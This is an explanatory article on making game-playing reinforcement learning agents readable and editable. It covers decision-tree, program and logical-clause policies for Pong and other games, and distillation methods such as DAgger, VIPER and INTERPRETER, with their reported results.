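# Reading and editing the learned rules of game-playing agents

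## Learned rules in game-playing agents and what it takes to inspect them

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes a game and chooses what to do next. Most strong agents of the past decade learned by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays a very large number of games and a training algorithm adjusts it so that choices followed by high scores become more frequent. Training usually produces a neural network, which turns a picture of the screen into a button press through a long series of multiplications and additions. The network can play very well, but a person who inspects it sees only numbers.

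Some researchers therefore build agents that act by rules a person can read, such as "if the ball is below the paddle, move down". The agent may learn these rules from play, or an algorithm may derive them from a trained network. People can then read the rules and change any they object to. Whether they manage this in practice depends a good deal on how many rules there are and what the rules refer to.

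### Pong as a decision problem

The Atari game Pong illustrates the basic terms. In the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a version for research, the agent moves the right-hand paddle, the computer moves the left-hand one, and each side tries to get the ball past the other. A state is a description of the game at one moment. An action is what the agent does in that state: move up, move down or stay. A reward is the number the agent receives after acting. In JAXAtari, an open-source rewrite of the Atari games, the reward is 1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent and 0 otherwise. The game ends when one side has 21 points.

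A policy is the part of the agent that picks an action for each state. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward the policy collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a study of readable policies for Atari games, use the standard definition of the expected return. Term by term, it comes to this:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

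Here π is the policy, r₀ is the reward for its first action, r₁ the reward for its second and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. 𝔼 stands for an average over the games the policy might play, since chance can affect both the game and the agent. With γ at 0.99, a point the agent wins 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point now. Without discounting, the return for a full game of Pong lies between −21 and 21. The return measures only how many points a policy wins, so two policies with equal returns can follow quite different rules, which is one reason to read the rules.

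The form in which an agent receives the state determines what its rules can refer to. The raw state in Pong is a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, or 100,800 numbers, and a rule about the 61,204th number would mean nothing to a reader. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) replaced the picture with an object-centric state, a list of the objects on the screen with each one's category, position, size and colour. Pong has three moving objects, the ball and the two paddles. Neural networks that learned from the positions of such objects played eight Atari games at least as well as networks that learned from pixels.

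OCAtari can read the list of objects from the console's 128 bytes of memory, a convenience that few settings outside games would offer. On seven games, this method scored 94 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. Two neural networks that had to find the objects in the picture scored 77 and 31 percent. Much of the research on readable rules starts from the memory-based lists, and so assumes that the agent knows where everything is.

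### One policy in three forms

At the start of a game in JAXAtari, the ball is at x = 78, y = 115. The agent's paddle is at x = 140, y = 96, and the opponent's is at x = 16, y = 115. Each y is measured from the top of the screen to the object's upper edge, so a larger y is lower down. The paddle is 16 pixels tall and the ball is 4, so their centers are level when ball.y − player.y equals 6. A simple policy for following the ball keeps this difference between 2 and 10.

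As a decision tree, the policy asks one question at a time until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds an action:

```
Is ball.y - player.y > 10?
├── yes: DOWN
└── no:  Is ball.y - player.y < 2?
         ├── yes: UP
         └── no:  STAY
```

As a Python program, the same policy is a chain of if-else statements:

```python
def policy(ball, player):
    gap = ball.y - player.y
    if gap > 10:
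        return "DOWN"
    elif gap < 2:
        return "UP"
    else:
        return "STAY"
```

As an ordered list of logical clauses, it looks like this, with ":-" standing for "if":

```
1.  down :- gap(ball, player) > 10.
2.  up   :- gap(ball, player) < 2.
3.  stay.
```

The agent follows the first clause whose condition holds, so the order matters. Clause 3 has no condition and always holds, so if it came first, the paddle would never move. Apart from such points of notation, the three forms are equivalent, and a few lines of code can translate a tree into a program without further learning.

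To trace the opening state by hand, subtract 96 from 115. The gap is 19, which is more than 10, so the agent moves down. Suppose the paddle then stands at y = 106 with the ball still at 115. The gap is now 9, neither above 10 nor below 2, and the agent stays. If the ball rises to y = 100, the gap is −6 and the agent moves up. Nothing else about the game affects the choice: the policy never consults the opponent's paddle or the score. It also ignores the direction of the ball, which a single frame does not reveal. (The OCAtari agents received the positions from the last two frames for this reason, or at least with this effect.)

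### The same policy inside a network

A neural network could make exactly the same choices. Delfosse and colleagues trained small networks on object positions, with two layers of 64 units. For Pong, such a network has 12 inputs (two coordinates for each of three objects in two frames), six outputs (one for each of the game's button combinations) and about 5,400 weights. Working out one action by hand would take more than 5,000 multiplications. The 128 intermediate results have no names, and the network contains no line such as "the ball is below the paddle." Networks that start from the picture have far more inputs. Qian and colleagues use four frames reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

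A computer can efficiently answer certain questions about why a decision tree reached its decision, but it cannot do the same for a network with several layers, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. Pablo Barceló and colleagues showed this in 2020, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites their result.

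A common substitute for reading the network is an importance map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that matter most to the output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the picture, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the screen. Applied to a network that follows the ball, this method would highlight the ball and the agent's paddle. If UP and DOWN were swapped, the agent would run away from the ball, but the map would stay the same because the same patches would matter just as much. Rudin (2018) made the same point about image classifiers in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that knowing which part of an image a classifier uses does not tell the user what it does with that part.

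Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested how far such maps support the explanations people draw from them. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the map for a trained agent highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks. This fitted a popular belief that agents learn to aim for such tunnels. They then mirrored the wall so that the gap moved to the other side, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle as well. If the agent were aiming at tunnels, the map should have shown a similar pattern around the new gap, but it did not.

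They also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. Their own experiments covered just two games, and they still thought the maps useful for suggesting hypotheses, as long as researchers then test them. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later found Pong agents that steered by the wrong object even though their saliency maps looked sensible.

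### Transparent and simulatable

A policy is transparent if someone can in principle follow every step from the state to the action, and simulatable if a person can do so in practice. Calling every decision tree readable and every network unreadable confuses these two properties.

The term simulatability comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which treats it as the strictest form of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton argued that no type of model is automatically simulatable, because a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

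Decision trees from real experiments can quickly grow too large for people to understand. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama derived a tree from a network that played Pong. The tree won by the maximum of 21 points and had 769 nodes, made up of 384 tests and 385 leaves. Computers could check some of its properties efficiently, which was the purpose of the work, but few people would read it through. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), Ringer and Tokic started from trees of up to 1,024 leaves for simulated control tasks and concluded that such trees often remain too complex for people to understand.

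*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between working out a single action and reading the entire policy. In a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves, a patient person can work out a single action by following ten tests, but reading the entire policy is impractical because the tree contains 1,023 tests. Inspection requires reading the entire policy, because tracing one action only explains why the agent moved up at that moment. To find out whether the agent ever does anything foolish, someone has to look at every branch, including those that the traced game never reached.

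Size affects how easy a policy is to follow, but Lipton pointed out that each input also needs to make sense on its own. Qian and colleagues use a neural network to compress each stack of Atari frames into 16 numbers, then fit decision trees to those numbers. A test on one of the 16 is as explicit as a test on the ball's height, but it has no obvious meaning in the game. Ringer and Tokic likewise accept that their count of leaves only approximates readability, because a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one without them. Qian and colleagues tested readability directly by giving participants game states and a readable policy and asking them to work out by hand what the agent would do.

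### Who wants readable rules, and why researchers use games

Game developers want rules they can edit, as Pong's built-in opponent illustrates. In JAXAtari, a programmer wrote the opponent's policy by hand, and it moves two pixels towards the ball on seven of every eight steps. A developer who wants an easier opponent can change the two to a one. A neural network has no such number to change, so the developer would have to retrain it and hope for the right result. People who play alongside an AI teammate instead need to anticipate what it will do, which is simulatability under time pressure.

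Researchers want to know what an agent has learned, and whether it wins for reasons that will still apply when the game changes. They disagree about how much this matters. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) lists among the open questions whether to develop interpretable agents outside domains that require transparency, and how to measure readability without user studies.

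Games are the usual test bed partly out of habit. The Arcade Learning Environment, which has made Atari games available to researchers since 2013, became the most common benchmark in reinforcement learning, so there are plenty of trained networks to compare. Games also suit the problem because they keep score, can be restarted at will, and let an experimenter hide an object or freeze an opponent to see whether the agent depended on it. Many games have few enough objects to fit in a short list, but not all do. In Ms. Pac-Man, the walls of the maze determine where the player can go, but OCAtari's object list leaves them out as background. Rules that work on a list of moving objects in Pong may not account for a maze.

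### The order of work

The first step is to obtain the rules in a readable form, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The agent can learn a readable policy directly, as rules, a tree, a graph, an equation or a program. Alternatively, a readable model can learn to imitate a network that already plays well, which is called distillation.

The next step is to make the rules short and clear enough to read. As the 1,024-leaf tree shows, this has to happen before anyone looks for mistakes. People who know the game then check the rules for conflicts with their own judgement, such as a condition on something irrelevant or an action that no sensible player would take. This check is necessary even when the agent's return is high, because a bad rule can still win points. After that, they edit the rules they object to.

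The last step is to check the result, because a change that looks harmless may ruin how the policy plays. In the shortening stage, Ringer and Tokic rerun the policy after each proposed cut, keep the cut only if the policy still performs well enough, and record what they changed.

In practice, a later step can lead back to an earlier one. Bastani and colleagues also derived a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified Pong with a single paddle. It played perfectly in their trial games, but a formal check found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle could miss the ball. They traced the failure to a region of the game where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. A second check proved that the corrected policy never loses.

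## Turning a trained network into rules

Distillation uses a trained network as a teacher. An algorithm records which action the network picks in each of many states, then fits a rule-based policy, the student, to those records. The algorithm doesn't need access to the network's internals, so it works on almost any network that turns states into actions. The difficult part is deciding which states to record.

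### Copying the teacher's games

In the simplest version, the teacher plays some games, the algorithm records each state with the action the teacher took, and a standard fitting routine builds a decision tree from the table. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. Its main weakness, which is not specific to trees, is that the table covers only states the teacher reached. If the teacher in Pong always keeps its paddle within a few pixels of the ball, the table contains no state in which the paddle is 60 pixels away. A student that copies the teacher almost perfectly will still make occasional mistakes, and a few in a row may leave its paddle 60 pixels from the ball. With no examples to learn from there, its next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess moves the paddle even further away.

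Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the student picks a wrong action in a state from the teacher's games, and let T be the number of steps in a game. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the student would make about Tε of them per game. But a mistake at one step can spoil every step after it, and adding this up over the game gives a total that grows with the square of its length:

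$$C(\text{student}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

C is the total cost of a game in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. With T = 1,000 steps and an error rate ε of one in a thousand, Tε is 1, or one mistake, while T²ε is 1,000, the maximum cost of a game. T²ε is a worst case, but some problems reach it.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its games contained no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. Recording more of the planner's games did not help, because the new games also lacked those states.

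*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) fitted lists of rules to networks that land a simulated spacecraft. The networks had a typical return of 221. Lists fitted by plain copying scored between −467 and −240 and almost never landed safely. More detailed lists agreed with the networks on a larger share of the states the networks visited, but they still crashed.

### Letting the student play

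Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The teacher plays, and the algorithm records each state with the teacher's action.
2. The algorithm fits a student to the records.
3. The student plays. For every state it reaches, the algorithm records what the teacher would have done there.
4. The algorithm adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new student to all of them and goes back to step 3.
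5. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps whichever student did best in validation.

In the Pong example, the first student drifts 60 pixels above the ball, the teacher labels those states DOWN, and the next tree has a rule for them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher as answering "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, supplying a better one. Labelling thousands of states this way would be tedious for a human expert, but a network can do it in seconds, which makes it a convenient teacher.

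Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human driver as the teacher. The track floats in space, and a kart can fall off at any point. Plain copying did not improve with more laps of data, since the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the student never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., students that trained on their own mistakes also learned to get unstuck. Letting the planner take over for part of the early rounds slightly raised the average distance Mario covered, from 2,980 to 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200. Ross and colleagues suspected that without this help, a Mario who was stuck for a whole round filled the data with examples from one spot.

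On the spacecraft task, DAgger raised the scores of Garrido-Merchán's rules to between −201 for the coarsest and 155 for the most detailed, compared with the network's 221. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upwards, plain copying did nearly as well as DAgger. Slight errors in the swing tend to correct themselves, unlike those of a lander, which hits the ground if it drifts off course.

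The mathematical guarantee for DAgger reflects this difference. With enough rounds, and leaving out a small constant, it comes to:

$$C(\text{student}) \le C(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

The error rate ε now refers to states that the students themselves reach. The new term u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake with little loss, u is small, and the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the game. If one wrong action can lose all the reward that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, even in states where a mistake does this much damage.

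### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER, the method behind their 769-node Pong tree, to concentrate on the states where a mistake is expensive. It needs a second kind of information from the teacher, the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and the teacher chooses every action after that. V(s) is the expected return if the teacher also chooses the action in s. VIPER gives each state this weight:

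$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the difference between following the teacher and taking the worst available action. The table below gives made-up Q-values for two states in Pong.

| State | Q(UP) | Q(STAY) | Q(DOWN) | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to pass just below the paddle | −0.90 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Ball travelling away, towards the opponent | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

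The teacher moves down in both states. In the first, any other action probably loses the point. In the second, the paddle has plenty of time to recover, so the choice hardly matters.

Suppose the records contain 50 quiet states for every urgent one. A tree that is right in all the quiet states and wrong in the urgent ones agrees with the teacher 98 percent of the time, but it misses the ball whenever the ball comes near. VIPER avoids this by drawing a new training set from the records, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight. The urgent state counts for 1.7 and the 50 quiet ones together for 1.0, so urgent states make up about 63 percent of the new set. VIPER then fits the tree with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time, choosing the test that helps most at each step. With the new set, CART is likely to separate the urgent states early.

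When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of the Q-value. Bastani and colleagues also proved a version of the DAgger guarantee in which a student performs nearly as well as its teacher if it is accurate in the critical states. The proof does not strictly cover decision trees, because it relies on convexity, a mathematical property that fitting a tree lacks. VIPER therefore applies the idea as a rule of thumb.

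In the Pong experiment, VIPER's weighting made the trees much smaller. To break even with the opponent, VIPER needed a tree of 31 nodes, while unweighted DAgger needed 127. To score 20, they needed 127 and 3,459 nodes, and for the perfect score of 21, they needed 769 and 7,967.

Kohler and colleagues later got less encouraging results on the original Atari Pong, where weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played about equally well on average. They offered several possible reasons: the teacher's Q-values may have been inaccurate, their trees could use a richer kind of test, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues had limited the depth. Their weighting formula also differs slightly from VIPER's, using the average Q-value over actions in place of V(s).

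Garrido-Merchán ran a similar comparison on CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The networks in that study had no Q-values, so the weight came from the gap between the scores of the two most favoured actions. A list of rules scored 78.5 points below the unweighted tree and 76.2 below the weighted tree, so the weighting made almost no difference there either. The evidence for the tenfold saving in size therefore comes from one set-up of one game. The evidence for letting the student play is much stronger, since plain copying failed in several quite different games and DAgger fixed those failures.

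### From a network to a Python program

Kohler and colleagues built a complete distillation method, INTERPRETER, around the DAgger loop. It first masks idle features, which are entries in the object list that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong or the ladders in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, masking cuts the list from 172 numbers to 54. INTERPRETER's trees can test either a single feature or the difference between two (an oblique test), so masking also cuts the number of possible pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. Without masking, the computer ran out of memory on games with long lists, such as Seaquest, Kangaroo and Space Invaders.

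INTERPRETER then runs ten rounds of data collection, each gathering 10,000 steps of play. The steps come from the teacher in the first round and from the latest tree after that. In each round, it labels every state with the teacher's action and fits a new tree to all the steps so far. If the teacher supplies Q-values, INTERPRETER also applies the VIPER weighting. Kohler and colleagues kept this option for its better theoretical guarantee, although it had made no difference in their tests.

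The user sets the maximum number of leaves in advance, and this limit is the main control over how much a reader has to read. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes, so a limit of 32 leaves allows at most 63 nodes, which Kohler and colleagues call a 64-node program.

After the tenth round, INTERPRETER plays the game with each of the ten trees and keeps the best, which may not be the last one. It then prints the chosen tree as a Python program, merging branches that lead to the same action.

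The procedure takes a few minutes on a single ordinary processor, most of it spent playing the game. Training the teacher is a much larger job. For the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues trained each network for 20 million steps on a computing cluster. They also used the version of the games in which the console sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so a student could not succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

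With only 16 nodes, the programs outscored their networks on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues describe the scores on the other two as comparable, but in their game-by-game results no program reached the network's level on Tennis. Kohler and colleagues point out that the player in Tennis moves in two dimensions and that the network plays differently on each side of the net, so a single small tree has to hold two strategies. A long object list cannot explain the gap, because Tennis has only 16 features.

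They also tried four simulated robots, whose controllers output continuous motor commands. The programs matched the network on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, the only two robots whose runs end if they fall over. Each leaf of the tree holds one fixed set of commands, which is plausibly too coarse for keeping balance, where a small error can end the run.

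The quality of the teacher also matters. Some of the networks for simple control tasks had not finished learning, and the trees fitted to them played badly and varied a lot from run to run. But a student can outplay a good teacher, as the 16-node programs did. Garrido-Merchán saw the same in KeyDoor, a small grid game in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Six clauses distilled from a well-trained network collected more return than the network in all fifteen repetitions. The network still made odd choices in some states, and the short list of general rules corrected them. When Garrido-Merchán stopped the network's training early, the distilled rules did worse than the network in ten of the fifteen repetitions.

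One of the programs that Kohler and colleagues printed plays Pong with six conditional tests and scores 15.5 out of 21. It is short enough to read in a minute, but its coordinates are rescaled, so a reader has to convert the number in a test like "paddle height minus ball height is at most −0.59" to pixels before picturing it on the screen.

### Searching for a program

INTERPRETER translates a tree into a program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched for the program directly, so their programs can contain arithmetic and refer to earlier moments in the game. They tested the method mainly on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the program sets the accelerator and steering from 29 sensor readings.

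A person first writes a sketch, a template that fixes the shape of the program and leaves blanks for the search to fill. The sketch for the car allowed if-then-else branches, each leading to a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that sets a control from three quantities: how far a reading is from its target, how much that gap has added up recently, and how fast the reading is changing. The search had to find the conditions for switching between controllers and the numbers inside each one.

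Searching for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a tiny edit can change the reward erratically. Verma and colleagues therefore trained a network first and searched for programs that act like it. They measured the distance between a program e and the network N as:

$$d(N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - N(h) \rVert$$

H is a set of recorded stretches of driving, and each term is the difference between the program's action and the network's at one point in those recordings. In each round, the current program drives a lap, and the algorithm adds the new readings to H along with the network's action for each. It then tries programs with a similar structure, starting with shorter ones, and tunes their numbers. It moves to the program whose actions are closest to the network's. The search ends when the reward stops improving.

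*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes this search as imitation learning through DAgger. Verma and colleagues see one difference, in that they aim for a high reward and copy the network only to guide the search towards it.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which were necessary. The table gives the average lap time in minutes and seconds on two tracks.

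| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program found without a network to copy | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |
| Program fitted only to the network's own laps | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |
| Program found without a sketch | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |

The fourth row is plain copying, which never produced a program that could finish the race because the search had no record of what to do once the car strayed slightly from the network's path. The last row shows how much the method depends on the person who wrote the sketch. Even with the full method, laps took about 13 percent longer than the network's on the easier track and 45 percent longer on the harder one.

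In return, the programs are easy to interpret. The accelerator program uses two of the 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, the target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale. Otherwise, it is 0.40. The rest of the program is the controller's constants, which are the same in both branches.

### Ordered clauses in Prolog

Garrido-Merchán's rule lists are programs in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical clauses like those for Pong in the previous section. The method has an extraction stage, which decides what the teacher would do in each state, and an induction stage, which turns the answers into clauses. (A later stage edits the finished program.)

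The agent can reach only 16,944 different states in KeyDoor, so the extraction stage can query the network in every one. Every state the student can reach therefore has a label. In larger games, DAgger supplies the states to query.

The induction stage builds the list one clause at a time. Each candidate clause pairs an action with up to three conditions. Its score is the share of the remaining states it covers multiplied by the share of those in which it gives the teacher's action, with more weight on states the teacher visits often. A clause that covers 40 percent of the remaining states and is right in 90 percent of them scores 0.36, while one that covers 10 percent and is always right scores only 0.10. The algorithm adds the highest-scoring clause to the list, sets aside the states it covers and repeats the search on the rest. The final clause has no conditions and gives the teacher's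 most common action in the remaining states.

Clauses can contain variables, which ordinary decision trees do not have. The following is a simplified version of the first six clauses of a list for DoorKey, a game similar to KeyDoor:

```
1.  move(D) :- path_to(goal, D).
2.  pick_up :- facing(key).
3.  open    :- facing(door), carrying(key).
4.  open    :- facing(door).
5.  move(D) :- path_to(key, D).
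6.  move(D) :- path_to(door, D).
```

D stands for whichever move leads along the shortest path, so clause 1 replaces a separate rule for each direction. It applies only when a path to the goal exists, which means the door is already open. The complete list has eight clauses and reads much like instructions for a person. A reader can see at once that clause 3 is redundant, because clause 4 tries to open the door whether or not the agent has the key. Much of the agent's skill comes from the route-finding routine behind `path_to`, which is outside the list. Garrido-Merchán chose conditions like `path_to` by hand, and the induction stage can only combine them.

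CartPole has nothing comparable to name, because its state is four numbers for the position and speed of the cart and the pole. The clauses become threshold tests on those numbers. Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen networks from different random seeds and distilled each one. The clause list scored lower than an ordinary CART tree on all fifteen, by the 78.5 points mentioned above. The networks themselves scored about 490.

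That margin is an average over six settings of how finely the list divides each measurement, and the coarse settings lower the list's average score. At the finest setting, with about 120 clauses, the list scored 479.6. Poorly placed thresholds do not seem to explain the gap, since moving them to the cut points a tree would choose made the CartPole scores worse on average. Garrido-Merchán blames the form of the list, which has to repeat a test in every clause that needs it, while many leaves of a tree can share one early test. On Acrobot the trees led by about 15 points. Garrido-Merchán counts this as a match, although the list again lost on all fifteen seeds.

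### What fidelity does and does not establish

Fidelity is how often a student chooses the same action as its teacher. It depends on the states used to measure it, and a harmless disagreement counts the same as a disastrous one.

On CartPole, the coarsest setting produced a list of nine clauses that amounts to the textbook answer of pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole is tipping. The list agreed with the network in about 90 percent of test states but scored about 210, less than half the network's score, because its small errors accumulated over the long balancing task. On DoorKey, a clause list with almost the same fidelity, 90.7 percent, played about as well as the network. Trees with access to similar conditions agreed with the network 98.7 percent of the time but played little or no better than the list. The list and the trees did equally well even on grid sizes absent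 from training.

Bastani and colleagues built an extreme case to justify their weighting. The agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. The best policy is to walk left and, at one square, step down to collect the top reward. A student that always walks left matches this policy everywhere except at that square, but it earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees with the policy at almost every step, yet it reaches a reward at the far end that is nearly as large as the top one.

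A high fidelity score shows only that the student usually does what the network does in states like those in the sample. Measuring how well the student plays requires running it in the game. Fidelity also doesn't show that the two choose an action for the same reason. For example, if the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball closely, a tree that tests the paddle's height will agree almost perfectly with a network that responds to the ball, and the difference will appear only when the paddle stops tracking the ball.

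For the same reason, reading the tree doesn't necessarily show how the network behaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong had a fault near the edge of the screen that the original network did not share, though they said they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. In the racing experiments, Verma and colleagues tested their networks and programs on four tracks that neither had seen in training. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs also steered far more smoothly, so a person who assumed that a program described the network would have been wrong about how the network drove.

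Someone who wants to rely on the tree's rules can let the tree play instead of the network, so that those rules choose the actions. Alternatively, they can keep the network and use the tree to decide what to test. If the tree's rules depend on the opponent's paddle, they can freeze the paddle and see whether the network plays worse. Replacing the network is simpler, but it means accepting weaker performance on Tennis or Walker2d, where no 64-node program matched the network.

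## Agents that learn or write their rules in readable form

There are two ways to get readable rules without distilling them from a trained network. Reinforcement learning can train a tree, program or clause list directly, using the game score to shape the rules. A language model can also write the rules as code or ordinary text, then revise them using records of games played with them.

### Why if-then rules are hard to train

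Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a network by following a gradient. For each weight, the algorithm estimates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected return, then moves the weight a little in the better direction.

An if-then rule gives the learning algorithm no gradient to follow, because the return is flat almost everywhere as a threshold changes, with a few jumps. For example, the Pong rule moves the paddle down when the gap between ball and paddle is more than 10. Positions are whole pixels, so raising the threshold to 10.4 changes no actions, but raising it to 11 changes the action in every state where the gap is 11. Choosing what to test is even harder, since there are no intermediate steps between a test on the ball's height and a test on the paddle's.

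An algorithm can improve a program by trial and error, changing a rule at random and keeping the change if the score rises. But Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) point out in *DiPRL* that this search wastes experience because it discards the step-by-step record of each game.

### Soft trees that harden after training

One way round the problem is to make each test gradual during training. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the yes-or-no test at each node with a number between 0 and 1:

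$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top x - \phi)}}$$

Here x is the list of features, β holds a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how steeply the answer changes from no to yes. The node sends a share μ of the decision down the "yes" branch and the rest down the "no" branch. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree outputs the average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by the shares.

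Suppose the Pong test compares the gap with a threshold φ of 10, and α is 0.5. A gap of 19 then counts as 99 percent "yes", a gap of 11 as 62 percent and a gap of 9 as 38 percent. Lowering the threshold to 9.5 raises the figure for a gap of 9 to 44 percent. If moving down improves the outcome when the gap is 9, the algorithm can use this difference to determine that the threshold should be lower.

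The soft tree is no easier to follow than a small network, because every leaf contributes to every action. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it into an ordinary decision tree after training. They reduce each node to a strict yes-or-no test on the feature with the largest weight, rescaling the threshold to match, and keep only the most probable action at each leaf.

Hardening can remove an input that a test needs. Suppose a node has learned a weight of 1 on the ball's height and −0.9 on the paddle's, with a threshold of 10, which is close to the useful test on the gap between them. Hardening drops the paddle's height and leaves "is the ball's height more than 10?" This is true almost everywhere on the screen, so the paddle would move to the bottom and stay there.

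Silva and colleagues report that their soft trees matched or beat neural networks in every game they tried. They report that the hardened trees, which are the ones a person can read, earned up to seven times the reward of a tree fitted to batches of recorded data, which is a weaker comparison. In a small test problem, they found that an algorithm that learns Q-values could settle on a wrong threshold even when it started from the right one, so they recommend training the trees by adjusting the action probabilities directly.

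### Paying to ask about a feature

Hardening is unnecessary if the policy is a strict tree throughout training. Topin, Milani and colleagues, in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, achieved this by changing the game instead of the tree. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a game as states, actions, rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another.)

In the enlarged game, the agent starts each turn knowing only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state. It can make an ordinary move or ask whether a feature is above some value. Asking carries a small penalty and narrows the bounds, but does not advance the original game. After an ordinary move, the bounds return to their widest setting.

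In Pong, for example, the agent could be given the gap as a ready-made feature between −200 and 200. The agent tests whether the gap is above 10. If it is, the bounds become 10 and 200, and the agent moves down. If not, the bounds become −200 and 10, and the agent might next test whether the gap is above 2. A person works through the Pong tree in the same way.

Standard algorithms need a modification before they can train a neural network to play the enlarged game. They normally estimate a move's value partly from the network's next input, but after every ordinary move that input contains only the widest bounds, which give no information about the state. Topin and colleagues therefore estimate returns with a second network, which receives the full state during training and is not part of the final policy.

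To extract the tree, a short program gives the first network the widest bounds and records its output. If the output is a question, the program creates a node, narrows the bounds for each of the two answers and queries the network again with each new set of bounds. If the output is a move, the program creates a leaf. The tree matches the network exactly because the network's output depends only on the bounds.

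The penalty for questions also keeps trees short. In a production puzzle with seven items, the extracted trees were about four levels deep, while VIPER's were about six. Both methods scored −4, the best possible, or very close to it. Topin and colleagues explain that a network trained without regard to tree size picks up needless complications, which VIPER then copies.

The other test was a three-lane road on which one lane is safe but gives 10 percent less reward and the other two have potholes. Scores depended heavily on the training algorithm. The best version scored 49.18 out of 50 with trees nearly ten levels deep, while VIPER scored 46.31 at a similar depth. Another version scored 45.39 with about one question per move, hardly better than the score of about 45 for always staying in the safe lane.

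These problems are very small. The road has one feature, and the largest production puzzle has ten yes-or-no features. Each question also concerns only one feature, so unless someone supplies the gap between the ball and the paddle as a feature, the agent has to compare the two through a long series of separate questions about each.

### Logical rules with weights

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, 2023) also uses weights to soften logical clauses. Its method, NUDGE, starts with conditions that a person supplies, such as whether two objects are close together. NUDGE builds candidate clauses from these conditions and keeps the ones that fit the choices of a trained network. This step makes the method partly distillation, since the network helps to pick the clauses. Reinforcement learning then uses the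 game score to set the weight of each clause.

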